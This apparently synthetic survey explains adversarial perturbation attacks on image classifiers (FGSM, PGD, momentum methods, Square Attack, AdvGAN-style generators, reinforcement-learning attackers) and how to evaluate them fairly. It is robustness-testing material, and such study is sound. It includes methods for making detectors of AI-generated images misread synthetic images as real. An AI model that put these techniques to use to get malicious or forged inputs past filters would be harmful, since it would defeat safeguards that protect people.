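# Generative and reinforcement-learning methods for crafting adversarial perturbations against classifiers

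## Adversarial perturbations, gradient attacks and the idea of a trained attacker

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. In the best-known cases, pixel changes too slight to notice make an image-recognition network mislabel, often with high confidence, a photograph it had labelled correctly. Engineers look for such perturbations to measure how robust a classifier is, and attackers may look for them to get a malicious program or a forged face past a filter. Most search methods follow the classifier's gradient, one input at a time. A smaller family trains a second neural network, either a generator or a reinforcement-learning agent, to produce the perturbations.

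### Classifiers, budgets and access

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers, and returns one score for each class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three brightness values per pixel, so $d$ is 150,528. Software usually scales these values to between 0 and 1. The loss $L(f(x), y)$ measures how badly the scores fit the true label $y$. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the true class, so it is near zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one.

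Training lowers the loss by changing the classifier's weights $\theta$. An attack leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by changing the input. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put both into one expression:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left( \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y) \right)$$

The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the perturbation $\delta$ that most increases the classifier's loss on a given input. The outer minimization is adversarial training, which fits the weights to inputs that the attack has perturbed.

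The meaning of a perturbation budget $\epsilon$ depends on the norm used to measure it. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value. Papers often quote it in steps of 8-bit brightness, so 8/255 allows each value to change by up to eight levels out of 255. The $L_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the square root of the summed squares. The $L_0$ norm counts how many entries changed (for images, usually how many pixels), regardless of how much each one changed. A budget under one norm cannot be converted into an equivalent budget under another. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) allowed 0.05 under $L_\infty$ and 5 under $L_2$. Changing all 150,528 values in an image by 0.05 gives a Euclidean length of about 19.4, so the $L_2$ budget permits far less total change but lets the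 attacker concentrate it in a small part of the image.

An untargeted attack raises the loss for $y$ and succeeds if the classifier predicts any other class. A targeted attack lowers the loss for a chosen class $t$ and succeeds only if the classifier predicts $t$. Targeted attacks are much harder than untargeted ones when the attacker cannot see the classifier. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran both versions of one attack, DeCoWA, against the same thirteen classifiers and defences. The untargeted version succeeded on 74.4% of attempts on average and the targeted version on 23.8%, even though the targeted version took 300 steps instead of ten.

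What the attacker can see of the target classifier decides which methods are open at all:

| Access | What the attacker sees | Usual approach |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Weights, and therefore gradients | Follow the gradient of the loss |
| Black-box with scores | Every class's score, for each query | Random search, or estimating the gradient from score differences |
| Black-box with labels | Only the predicted class, for each query | Search near the boundary between two classes |
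| Black-box without queries | Nothing | Attack a surrogate classifier and rely on transfer |

A query is one input submitted to the target classifier. A surrogate is a fully known classifier that the attacker uses in place of the target to build the attack. Transfer occurs when a perturbation built on one classifier succeeds against another.

The attack success rate also needs a definition wherever it is reported. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of clean inputs and an attack flips 40% of those. The success rate is 40% if the tester considers only inputs the classifier originally got right, and 43% if the tester counts every wrong answer across all inputs. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs the classifier still gets right under attack, is 57% either way.

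### Following the gradient

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ lists, for every input value, how fast the loss rises as that value rises. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned it into an attack with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\right)$$

The attack changes every input value by the full budget, increasing it where the gradient is positive and decreasing it where the gradient is negative. If the loss were linear in the input, this would be the best change under an $L_\infty$ budget, because each value would affect the loss separately and changing any of them by less would not increase the loss.

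In a three-feature example, a linear classifier has weights $w = (2, -1, 0.5)$ and offset $-0.6$, and predicts the positive class when $w \cdot x - 0.6$ is above zero. The input $x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.6)$ belongs to the positive class. Its score is $1.0 - 0.4 + 0.3 - 0.6 = 0.3$, which the logistic function turns into a probability of 0.574, so the classifier is right. The cross-entropy loss is 0.554, and its gradient with respect to $x$ is $(-0.851, 0.426, -0.213)$. With a budget of 0.1, FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient and moves the input to $(0.4, 0.5, 0.5)$. The new score is $0.8 - 0.5 + 0.25 - 0.6 = -0.05$, so the classifier now predicts the wrong class, and the loss rises to 0.718. Of the eight ways to move all three features up or down by 0.1, only this one changes the prediction, so random noise of the same size would usually fail.

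The score fell by 0.35, which is the budget times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum grows with the number of features while the largest change to any one feature stays at $\epsilon$, so in an image with many thousands of values, many invisible changes can add up to a large change in the score. For a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% with a budget of 0.25. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, since they also behave almost linearly around an input. The attack works on deep networks, but some later evidence counts against this explanation. Many networks divide the input space into regions and are exactly linear inside each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted the regions along a line from the clean input and found more in the FGSM direction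 than in a random direction.

If the loss bends on the way, several short steps should do better than one long one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size $\alpha$:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}), y)\right)\right)$$

The projection $\Pi$ brings the result back inside the budget. Under $L_\infty$ it clips every value to within $\epsilon$ of the original. PGD starts from a random point inside the budget, and a careful tester restarts it several times and keeps the best result. The same loop started from $x$ itself is usually called I-FGSM. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) describes this distinction.

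Evidence suggests that PGD finds perturbations close to the strongest that any gradient-based attack can find. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many perturbations that were far apart but had nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find much better ones, but granted that isolated better maxima could exist. PGD is now the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

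A perturbation that suits one classifier very well may do little to another. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, describe this as a matter of fit: one FGSM step underfits the surrogate, and repeated steps overfit it, ending in a local maximum that other classifiers do not share. Their remedy, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total of past gradients and steps in the direction of the total:

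$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}), y)}{\|\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}), y)\|_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

The decay factor $\mu$ sets how long old gradients count, and with $\mu = 0$ the method is I-FGSM again. Dividing by the sum of absolute values keeps a step with an unusually large gradient from swamping the rest. Setting $\alpha$ to $\epsilon$ divided by the number of steps keeps the result inside the budget without any clipping. Dong and colleagues built untargeted perturbations on one ImageNet classifier, Inception v3, and tried them on others. The success rates in per cent were:

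| Attack | Inception v3 (surrogate) | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3 | 28.2 | 25.3 | 4.8 |
| I-FGSM | 100.0 | 22.8 | 16.2 | 4.1 |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0 | 48.8 | 35.6 | 7.8 |

I-FGSM's perturbations fool the classifier they were crafted against more often than FGSM's do, but they fool other classifiers less often. Adding momentum recovers much of that loss, though most of the perturbations still fail to transfer.

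### Square Attack: search without a gradient

When the attacker can see the classifier's scores but not its weights, the usual baseline is Square Attack, which Andriushchenko and colleagues built on random search. It tracks the margin, which is the true class's score minus the highest score of any other class, and succeeds when the margin drops below zero. The $L_\infty$ version starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each shifted by plus or minus $\epsilon$ in every colour channel. It then picks a square at a random position, sets the perturbation inside it to plus or minus $\epsilon$ at random for each channel, and submits the image. The attack keeps the square if the margin has shrunk, and otherwise discards it and draws another. The squares get smaller on a fixed schedule, going from about 50 pixels a side to 3 on a 224-pixel image with a limit of 10,000 queries.

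On 1,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 0.05, the attack never failed against the network ResNet-50 and needed 73 queries on average, with a median of 11. Against VGG-16 the median was one query, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half the images. The shape of the change matters, because changing the same number of randomly scattered pixels, with everything else equal, took 339 queries on average against ResNet-50.

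Square Attack is also a useful check on white-box results. Some defences make a classifier's gradients uninformative without removing the perturbations that defeat it. This is called gradient masking, and it causes PGD to overestimate robustness. Andriushchenko and colleagues give the example of a handwritten-digit classifier adversarially trained under $L_\infty$. Under an $L_2$ budget of 2.5, its robust accuracy was 36.0% against PGD with 100 restarts but only 2.4% against a single run of Square Attack.

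It remains the attack that new methods try to outperform, and *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) still uses it as the main comparison. The paper's results suggest that it is less effective against models that are not convolutional. Its stripes exploit a sensitivity of convolutional networks, which process an image through small sliding filters. The median number of queries was 31 against the convolutional Inception v3 and 102 against a vision transformer, a newer design that processes the image as a set of patches. The averages were close, at 221 and 204 respectively.

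### Generative adversarial networks

Many trained attackers borrow their design from the generative adversarial network (GAN), which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced as a way to produce realistic data. "Adversarial" here refers to a contest between two networks and has nothing to do with perturbing a classifier's input. A generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into a sample, for instance an image. A discriminator $D$ takes a sample and outputs the probability that it came from the real data. Training plays them against each other:

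$$\min_G \max_D \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x} \log D(x) + \mathbb{E}_{z} \log\left(1 - D(G(z))\right)$$

The discriminator is trained to raise this value by scoring real samples near one and generated samples near zero, while the generator is trained to lower it. In practice, training alternates between one or a few discriminator steps and one generator step. Early in training, the discriminator rejects generated samples so confidently that the second term flattens and gives the generator almost no gradient, so Goodfellow and colleagues had the generator maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead.

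In theory, the game ends when the generated data match the real distribution and the discriminator outputs one half for every input, but the proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that with real networks the problem is neither convex for the generator nor concave for the discriminator, and the usual convergence guarantees do not apply. A common failure is collapse, where the generator maps many noise vectors to the same output.

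To turn this into an attack, the designer feeds the generator a clean input, has it output a perturbation, and adds a loss term that rewards errors by the classifier. The discriminator then keeps the perturbed input looking natural. It is optional, since a limit on the perturbation's norm can partly serve the same purpose.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to make decisions by trial and error. At each step the agent receives a state, which describes the situation, and picks an action. It then receives a reward, a single number, and the next state. The rule by which it picks is the policy, usually a network that outputs a probability for each action. A run of steps from start to finish is an episode, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, the sum of the rewards over an episode:

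$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Unlike in supervised learning, nobody supplies the right action for each state, a difference that *Neural and Tensor Networks in the Study of Quantum Annealing Processors* (2026) stresses. The agent therefore has to balance trying new actions against repeating those that have earned high rewards. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, separates value-based methods, which estimate the return each action will bring, from policy-based methods, which adjust the policy itself.

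In a reinforcement-learning attack, the state might be the current image and the classifier's scores, an action might change one patch, and the reward might be the resulting fall in the true class's score. The episode ends when the classifier errs or the queries run out. Because the reward is just a number, no gradient has to pass through the classifier. The method therefore works with black-box access and suits inputs such as computer programs, where changes are discrete. But each reward requires at least one query.

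Some reinforcement-learning agents train on many images and then apply what they have learned to new ones, which makes them trained attackers. Krone and colleagues instead train a new agent for each image and discard it afterwards, so their method is a per-input attack even though it uses reinforcement learning.

### One search per input, or one network for all

FGSM, PGD and Square Attack all start from nothing on each input. They try to solve the inner maximum in the formula of Mądry and colleagues for that $x$ alone, and the work done on one image does not help with the next. A trained attacker replaces all those searches with a single one, over the weights $\phi$ of a network $G_\phi$ that maps inputs to perturbations:

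$$\max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \, L\left(f(x + G_\phi(x)),\, y\right) \quad \text{with } \|G_\phi(x)\| \le \epsilon$$

*Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) treats this as a general technique that many fields found separately. When someone must solve similar problems repeatedly, a network can learn to predict the solution from the problem. The linear classifier above is the ideal case because its best perturbation is $(-0.1, 0.1, -0.1)$ for every positive input, so a network could learn it once and reuse it without weakening the attack. In a deep classifier the best perturbation differs from input to input, so the attack depends on how much of it the attacking network can predict.

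The speedup can be very large. In one of Amos's examples, from a different application, a trained network took 0.4 milliseconds to match solutions that took 8 seconds to compute from scratch. PGD needs a forward and a backward pass through the classifier for every step, while a generator needs only one forward pass of its own. In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018) timed their generator, AdvGAN, at under 0.01 seconds for 1,000 inputs, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM and more than three hours for a slow optimisation-based attack.

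Those times exclude training, which can cancel out the time saved. Suppose a generator goes through 50,000 training images 60 times. That takes three million forward and backward passes through the classifier, as many as PGD with 40 steps needs for 75,000 images. The test set of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has only 10,000 images, so PGD would be faster for testing one classifier on it once. Training an attacker is worthwhile when new inputs keep arriving, or when access to the target ends after training.

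A generator's perturbations may also transfer better to other classifiers, though this benefit is more speculative. A search on one input can exploit any quirk of the surrogate near that input, which is how I-FGSM scores 100% on its surrogate but 22.8% on a similar model. A generator uses the same weights for all inputs, which should push it towards patterns that work on many images and perhaps on many classifiers. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues partly supports this. Its best generator averaged 75.1% over the thirteen classifiers and defences, about twice the 38.3% of MI-FGSM. But the best per-input attack reached 91.2% by averaging gradients over transformed images and randomly perturbed versions of the surrogate, so sharing weights across inputs is evidently one of several ways to reduce overfitting.

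On any single input $x$, though, a trained attacker $G_\phi$ can do no more damage to $f$ than the best perturbation within the budget, so its average damage over inputs cannot exceed the average of those maxima. It can beat PGD where PGD stops at a poor local optimum, but it will usually fall short of the best perturbation, because training optimizes average damage, which a few difficult inputs barely affect, and because new inputs may differ from those in training.

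Image attacks are also a hard case for the technique. According to Amos, networks that predict solutions outright work best when the solution is predictable from the problem and has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A CIFAR-10 perturbation has 3,072 dimensions, and an ImageNet one has about 150,000. There are also many possible solutions to predict, because Mądry and colleagues found many scattered maxima. Training a network to copy PGD's output would therefore be a poor plan, since the network could average different maxima. The maxima are nearly orthogonal, so if every entry is $\pm\epsilon$, averaging two of them gives zero in about half the entries. Training directly on the classifier's loss avoids this problem because any effective perturbation is acceptable.

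In a robustness test, an attack's strength matters more than its speed. Robust accuracy is defined by the worst perturbation within the budget, and a trained attacker's failure on an input doesn't prove that no successful perturbation exists. PGD's failure doesn't prove this either, but a tester can rerun PGD with more steps and restarts on the inputs where it failed. This isn't possible with a generator that maps each input to one fixed perturbation. Amos describes "semi-amortized" methods that combine the two approaches, in which a network learns the starting point and ordinary gradient steps then refine it for the individual problem.

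## Setting up a fair test: access, budget, baselines and cost

Before training an attacker, a tester has to settle what information about the target classifier the attack may use, how far it may change an input, which other attacks it should outperform and how many inputs there are to attack. The terms "white-box" and "black-box" describe the attacker's knowledge only roughly. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that researchers used them for slightly different conditions, and instead listed what the attacker might have access to: the classifier's architecture and weights; its training algorithm and training data; any random choices it makes when it runs; and queries, which may return scores or only the top label. They argue that a convincing test should give the attacker at least the architecture and the training algorithm, and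 should allow queries.

Trained attackers also need data, so *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, sorts attacks partly by how much data the attacker has and how closely it resembles the target's training data. A tester with only a handful of images can run PGD or Square Attack on them but cannot train a useful generator.

### Matching the method to the access

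A tester who has the weights should run PGD first, since it needs no training and is usually stronger than a generator. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Song and Jung, 2026) compares attacks that aim to change only about 10% of an ImageNet photograph's pixels. PGD$_0$, a version of PGD that limits the number of changed pixels, succeeded on 100% of images against the ResNet-50 whose gradients it used. Three existing generators trained against the same network succeeded on 75% to 81%. A white-box test that uses only a generator therefore cannot support a claim of robustness.

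If the weights are hidden but a similar public model can serve as a surrogate, a generator is a reasonable choice. In Song and Jung's comparison, the three generators averaged 25% to 33% on five other convolutional networks and PGD$_0$ averaged 19%, but this ranking reverses when every image must meet the pixel budget. The generator should be compared with a per-input attack designed for transfer, because plain PGD overfits the surrogate. OPS, the strongest such attack in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, transferred better than any generator they tested.

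The choice of surrogate can decide the result. *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (Awad, Elhady and colleagues, 2026) trained networks to alter AI-generated images so that detectors take them for real photographs, and measured recall, the share of AI-generated images that a detector flags. A network trained against RINE, a detector built on a large vision transformer, cut the recall of the small convolutional detector GramNet to 6%. A network trained against GramNet left RINE's recall at 96%, the same as with no attack, so a test that used GramNet as the surrogate would have made RINE look robust.

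An attacker who can query the target but has no surrogate model has two options, random search and reinforcement learning. Square Attack is the natural starting point if the target returns every class's score, but the ordinary version doesn't work if the target returns only a label. For a reinforcement-learning agent that learns across images, the query count has to include the queries used in training.

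Many commercial services fall between these cases and return scores for only the few most likely classes. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to classifiers that return only the top class and its score. In targeted attacks, their version clearly beat the previous best method for that setting but mostly lost to SignFlip, which uses only the label. Testers should therefore include baselines that use less information than the classifier provides.

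### Giving the baselines the same advantages

New attacks often look better than old ones because they have more resources. Suya and colleagues re-examined ODS-RGF, which uses the gradients of four surrogate classifiers to choose the directions it tries on the target. It needed 1,242 queries on average, compared with 2,317 for Square Attack without surrogates. They then combined Square Attack with the same four surrogates in a simple way, first trying perturbations built on the surrogates and running Square Attack only on the images where those failed. This combination averaged 117 queries and succeeded on every image, while ODS-RGF succeeded on 97.7%. A method that trains a generator on surrogates and then refines its output with queries should be compared with this combined baseline, since plain Square Attack doesn't use surrogates.

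Old baselines cause a similar problem. Wang and colleagues ran more than a hundred transfer attacks under shared settings and found that several later gradient attacks did worse than VMI-FGSM, which steadies each step with gradients from nearby points. VMI-FGSM averaged a 52.7% success rate over their thirteen classifiers and defences, while AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM averaged 36.3% and 39.9%. Beating only FGSM and MI-FGSM is weak evidence that a generator improves on existing attacks.

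Per-input attacks also need enough time. Researchers usually compare them at an equal number of steps, often ten for untargeted attacks, but some attacks take longer per step than others. In targeted attacks on the network DenseNet-201, Suya and colleagues found that one I-FGSM variant, MIDI-FGSM, was slightly behind another, SMI-FGSM, at equal step counts. With 30 minutes per batch of images, MIDI-FGSM came out ahead because its steps took about half as long. Its success rate also rose from under 20% to nearly 80% when it ran for long enough, so stopping it early would have made any competing attack look better by comparison.

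More attack steps do not always improve transfer. Against an adversarially trained Inception v3, transfer success peaked at around ten steps, even though the loss on the surrogate kept rising. Success on the surrogate is also a poor basis for deciding when to stop, since it reached 100% almost immediately, while success on the target was still low. The safest comparison plots each attack's success on the target against running time.

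### When training pays off

Suppose training an attacker costs $T$, each use of it costs $g$, and a per-input attack costs $s$ per input. For $N$ inputs the trained attacker costs $T + Ng$ in total and the per-input attack costs $Ns$, so training pays off when

$$N > \frac{T}{s - g}$$

$T$, $s$ and $g$ can be measured in seconds, money or queries, provided all three use the same unit. If $g$ is as large as $s$, training a generator never saves anything. The earlier estimate that a generator has to attack 75,000 images before it saves work over 40-step PGD follows from this rule, with $T$ at three million passes through the classifier, $s$ at 40 and $g$ close to zero. Training usually has to be repeated for each new target classifier, so a tester comparing ten defences should apply the rule to each one separately.

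Awad and colleagues applied this rule to running time on four detectors of AI-generated images. They compared their trained network with two iterative gradient attacks, MIG and MuMoDIG, which replace the gradient at a single image with an average along a path of images. The training times below are their average number of epochs (passes through the training data) multiplied by the time per epoch:

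| Detector | Training time | MIG, per image | Break-even against MIG | MuMoDIG, per image | Break-even against MuMoDIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D³ | 2.7 hours | 15.78 s | 608 images | 5.55 s | 1,730 images |
| GramNet | 47 minutes | 0.37 s | 7,956 images | 0.49 s | 5,954 images |
| RINE | 2.8 hours | 7.79 s | 1,296 images | 2.16 s | 4,693 images |
| SPAI | 3.2 hours | 8.85 s | 1,322 images | 2.35 s | 4,998 images |

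Once trained, the network took about 0.013 seconds per image regardless of the detector, while the gradient attacks take longer on larger detectors. The speedup over MIG therefore ranges from 28 times on GramNet to 1,195 times on D³, and the speedup over MuMoDIG ranges from 37 to 420 times. GramNet takes the least time to train against but has the highest break-even counts, because the gradient attacks are also fast on it.

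An attack network that is much faster per image can still make the whole test slower, because it must first be trained. Awad and colleagues attacked 2,000 images from each of five image-synthesis models and trained a separate network for each pair of detector and synthesis model. For one batch of 2,000 images, training saved time over MIG on three of the four detectors, but over MuMoDIG only on D³. Reusing one network for all 10,000 images would exceed every break-even count in the table, but the attack would be somewhat weaker. Against D³, recall on images from the synthesis model BigGAN was still 43% after attacks by networks that had not trained on those images.

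The time comparison is meaningful only if the attacks are about equally strong, and here they were. With full access to the detector, the trained network cut average recall from 90% to 0.7%, MIG to 1.6% and MuMoDIG to 0.35%. However, MIG and MuMoDIG had a fixed budget of 16/255 under $L_\infty$, while the trained network had only a training penalty on the size of its changes.

The runtime table omits ordinary PGD, which would have been harder to beat on time. PGD reduced average recall to 2.9%, and to zero on every detector except RINE. It needs only one gradient per step, so it should run considerably faster than either path-averaging attack. If it took a tenth of MIG's time on D³, the break-even count would rise from 608 images to about 6,100.

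The rule also assumes that the tester accepts the trained attacker's failures. In a robustness test it is better to run the per-input attack on whatever the trained attacker missed. If it misses a share $m$ of the inputs, and those cost the usual $s$ each, the break-even point moves to

$$N > \frac{T}{(1-m)\,s - g}$$

GPG, the strongest of Song and Jung's three existing generators on ResNet-50 itself, missed about 19% of images. When $g$ is negligible, that miss rate raises the break-even count by 24%. The missed images are also likely to be the harder ones, which would raise the count further.

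The speed claims for generators go back to AdvGAN, whose 2018 timings show how much the advantage depends on the attack used for comparison. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that AdvGAN needs extra time for training but give no figure. The optimisation-based attack needed more than three hours for 1,000 inputs, so if training took one hour, AdvGAN would take less total time after at most 334 inputs. FGSM took only 0.06 seconds for 1,000 inputs, so AdvGAN would need at least 60 million to make up the same hour. Speed was therefore a good reason to prefer AdvGAN to the optimisation-based attack but hardly a reason to prefer it to FGSM, for which it would have to be the stronger attack. Training time also matters for attacks that save queries by using substitute models. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that these attacks rarely count the computation needed to train the substitutes, which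 is especially high on ImageNet.

### Counting successes, queries and changed pixels

Wang and colleagues count every wrong answer as a success, so errors the classifier already makes on clean images can make up most of the success rate. Against their adversarially trained classifier, the weaker untargeted attacks, FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM, score 40.0%, 39.7% and 40.6%. The most likely explanation is that the classifier mislabels nearly 40% of the clean images, in which case these attacks cause few additional errors. Targeted attacks, which gain little from errors on clean images, mostly score below 1% against the same classifier.

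Song and Jung avoid this by counting only images that each target classifies correctly, but then each target has its own set of test images. At an attack success rate of 40%, a classifier with 80% clean accuracy has a robust accuracy of 48%, and one with 60% clean accuracy has a robust accuracy of 36%. Reporting clean accuracy next to the success rate lets readers convert between the two conventions.

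Any processing between the attack and the classifier should also be tested without the attack. Awad and colleagues found that JPEG compression at quality 75 cut GramNet's recall from 93.5% to 0.5% on unattacked images. An attack that did nothing would therefore seem nearly perfect if it were measured only after compression.

Query counts are also misleading, because most papers average them over successful attacks only. Suppose attack A fools the classifier on 50 of 100 images, using 100 queries each. Attack B succeeds on the same 50 images with the same number of queries, and on another 40 with 600 queries each. B does at least as well as A on every image, but its mean is 322 queries and A's is 100.

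Average queries per success can make an attack that fails more often look more efficient, as happened in the evaluation of Square Attack. Under an $L_2$ budget on Inception v3, Square Attack averaged 1,100 queries per success, while SimBA, a random search that tries fixed directions one at a time, averaged 651. But SimBA failed on 35.5% of images, compared with 7.1% for Square Attack. When Andriushchenko and colleagues recomputed the averages over the images on which all the compared attacks had succeeded, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA 647.

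Averaging only over the images that both attacks fool makes the comparison fair, but it discards the difficult images, where a stronger attack shows its advantage. Another remedy is to count every failure as using the full query limit. With a limit of 10,000, A's average becomes 5,050 and B's 1,290. These averages depend on the limit, so a curve of the success rate against the number of queries is more informative than any single average.

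The perturbation budget, too, may hold only on average. If one image has 2% of its pixels changed and another 18%, the mean meets a 10% budget, but the second image far exceeds it. A per-input attack such as PGD enforces the limit on each image by projection. Many generators instead learn it through a penalty in the training loss, which lets them change difficult images more than easy ones. Song and Jung found that more than 60% of the perturbations from GPG and from TSAA, another of the three generators, exceeded the 10% pixel budget, even though the averages were 11.7% and 10.9%. AdvGAN's loss likewise includes a penalty, averaged over the inputs, that discourages but does not forbid perturbations longer than a chosen $L_2$ length.

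Clipping finished perturbations to fit the budget makes the test valid but can make the attack look much weaker than it needs to be. For attacks that limit the sum of absolute changes, *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) also capped the change to any single value. When finished perturbations were clipped to this cap, success rates differed by up to 88 percentage points from those of attacks that respected the cap throughout their search. A generator should therefore have the limit built into its output during training, so that it learns to use the budget it will have in the test.

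The tester can check the results of any attack independently. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) resubmits every successful input to the classifier and confirms that it is misclassified, that the number of changed pixels is within the limit and that all values lie between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues recommend saving perturbed images in a standard format such as PNG before testing them, because attacks often compute with fractional brightness values that such files cannot store. Some perturbations may stop working after rounding, and those should count as failures.

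## Training a generator against a classifier whose weights are known

When a tester has the target classifier's weights, a generator can learn directly from the classifier's gradients. The designer still has to decide how to reward errors, how to limit the perturbation and whether to add a discriminator. AdvGAN's loss has one term for each of these choices, and later papers often use AdvGAN as their baseline.

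### One training step of AdvGAN

AdvGAN uses three networks. The generator $G$ takes an image $x$ and outputs a perturbation of the same shape, which gives the perturbed image $x' = x + G(x)$. The discriminator $D$ scores how real $x'$ looks. The target classifier $f$ keeps its weights frozen and supplies the fooling loss. After training, the attack needs only the generator, so Xiao and colleagues call the setting "semi-whitebox". For a targeted attack on class $t$, the losses are

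$$L_{adv} = \mathbb{E}_x \max\left(\max_{i \ne t} f(x')_i - f(x')_t,\; 0\right)$$

$$L_{GAN} = \mathbb{E}_x \log D(x) + \mathbb{E}_x \log\left(1 - D(x')\right)$$

$$L_{hinge} = \mathbb{E}_x \max\left(0,\; \|G(x)\|_2 - c\right)$$

$$L = L_{adv} + \alpha L_{GAN} + \beta L_{hinge}$$

The fooling loss is the amount by which the highest score among the other classes exceeds the target class's score, and it is zero once the target class has the highest score. The hinge term penalizes only the part of the perturbation's $L_2$ norm above a chosen bound $c$. Training updates the generator to lower the total loss $L$ and the discriminator to raise it.

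Suppose the generator has to turn a handwritten 3 into a 7, with invented settings $c = 3$, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 2$. The classifier scores the perturbed image at 4.1 for a 3 and 2.6 for a 7, with every other digit lower. The discriminator outputs 0.8 for the clean image and 0.3 for the perturbed one, and the perturbation is 3.5 long. One generator update might then bring the scores to 3.8 and 2.9, the discriminator's output for the perturbed image to 0.35 and the length to 3.2:

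| Term | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling loss | 4.1 − 2.6 = 1.5 | 3.8 − 2.9 = 0.9 |
| GAN loss | log 0.8 + log 0.7 = −0.58 | log 0.8 + log 0.65 = −0.65 |
| Hinge loss | 3.5 − 3 = 0.5 | 3.2 − 3 = 0.2 |
| Total | 1.5 − 0.58 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.92 | 0.9 − 0.65 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.65 |

The discriminator's update then raises its output for the clean image and lowers it for the perturbed one. This increases the total again, so the generator has to keep improving.

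AdvGAN backpropagates the gradient of the fooling loss through the frozen classifier to the perturbed image, exactly as PGD does. It then backpropagates the gradient through the generator to update the generator's weights, whereas PGD would update the image itself.

The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the relative importance of the terms. With $\beta = 2$, removing 0.1 of excess length lowers the total loss as much as closing the score margin by 0.2. A larger $\alpha$ puts more weight on passing the discriminator relative to fooling the classifier, and a larger $\beta$ penalises excess length more heavily. The fooling loss stops at zero, so training does not push an image any further once the target class scores slightly higher than every other class.

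The formula above contains logarithms, but Xiao and colleagues used squared errors to make training more stable. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also use squared errors in *PAR-AdvGAN*, an iterated descendant of AdvGAN. Their discriminator minimises $(1 - D(x))^2 + D(x')^2$, and their generator minimises $(1 - D(x'))^2$ along with its other terms. They found that the gradient of $\log(1 - D)$ explodes as $D$ approaches one. At $D = 0.99$ its magnitude is 100, compared with 0.02 for the gradient of $(1 - D)^2$.

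### What the discriminator contributes

Xiao and colleagues tested the loss terms on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, limiting the change to each pixel to 0.3. A generator trained on the fooling loss plus a plain $L_2$ norm penalty succeeded in 86.2% of attacks. Replacing the plain penalty with the hinge raised this to 91.1%, and adding the discriminator raised it to 98.3%.

The first gain makes sense, because a plain penalty keeps shrinking perturbations that are already small enough. In the example above, it would penalise the full length of 3.5 rather than the excess of 0.5. The second gain is harder to explain, since the discriminator rewards realism rather than misclassification. It may stabilise training or steer the generator towards stroke-like changes that also affect the classifier, but the ablation does not separate these effects. Both reduced losses also weight every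 term at one, and better weights might have narrowed the gap.

By contrast, Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, got worse results when they added a discriminator's loss to their fooling loss for perturbations meant to work on any image. A discriminator evidently helps some designs and hurts others, so a paper that uses one should also report results without it.

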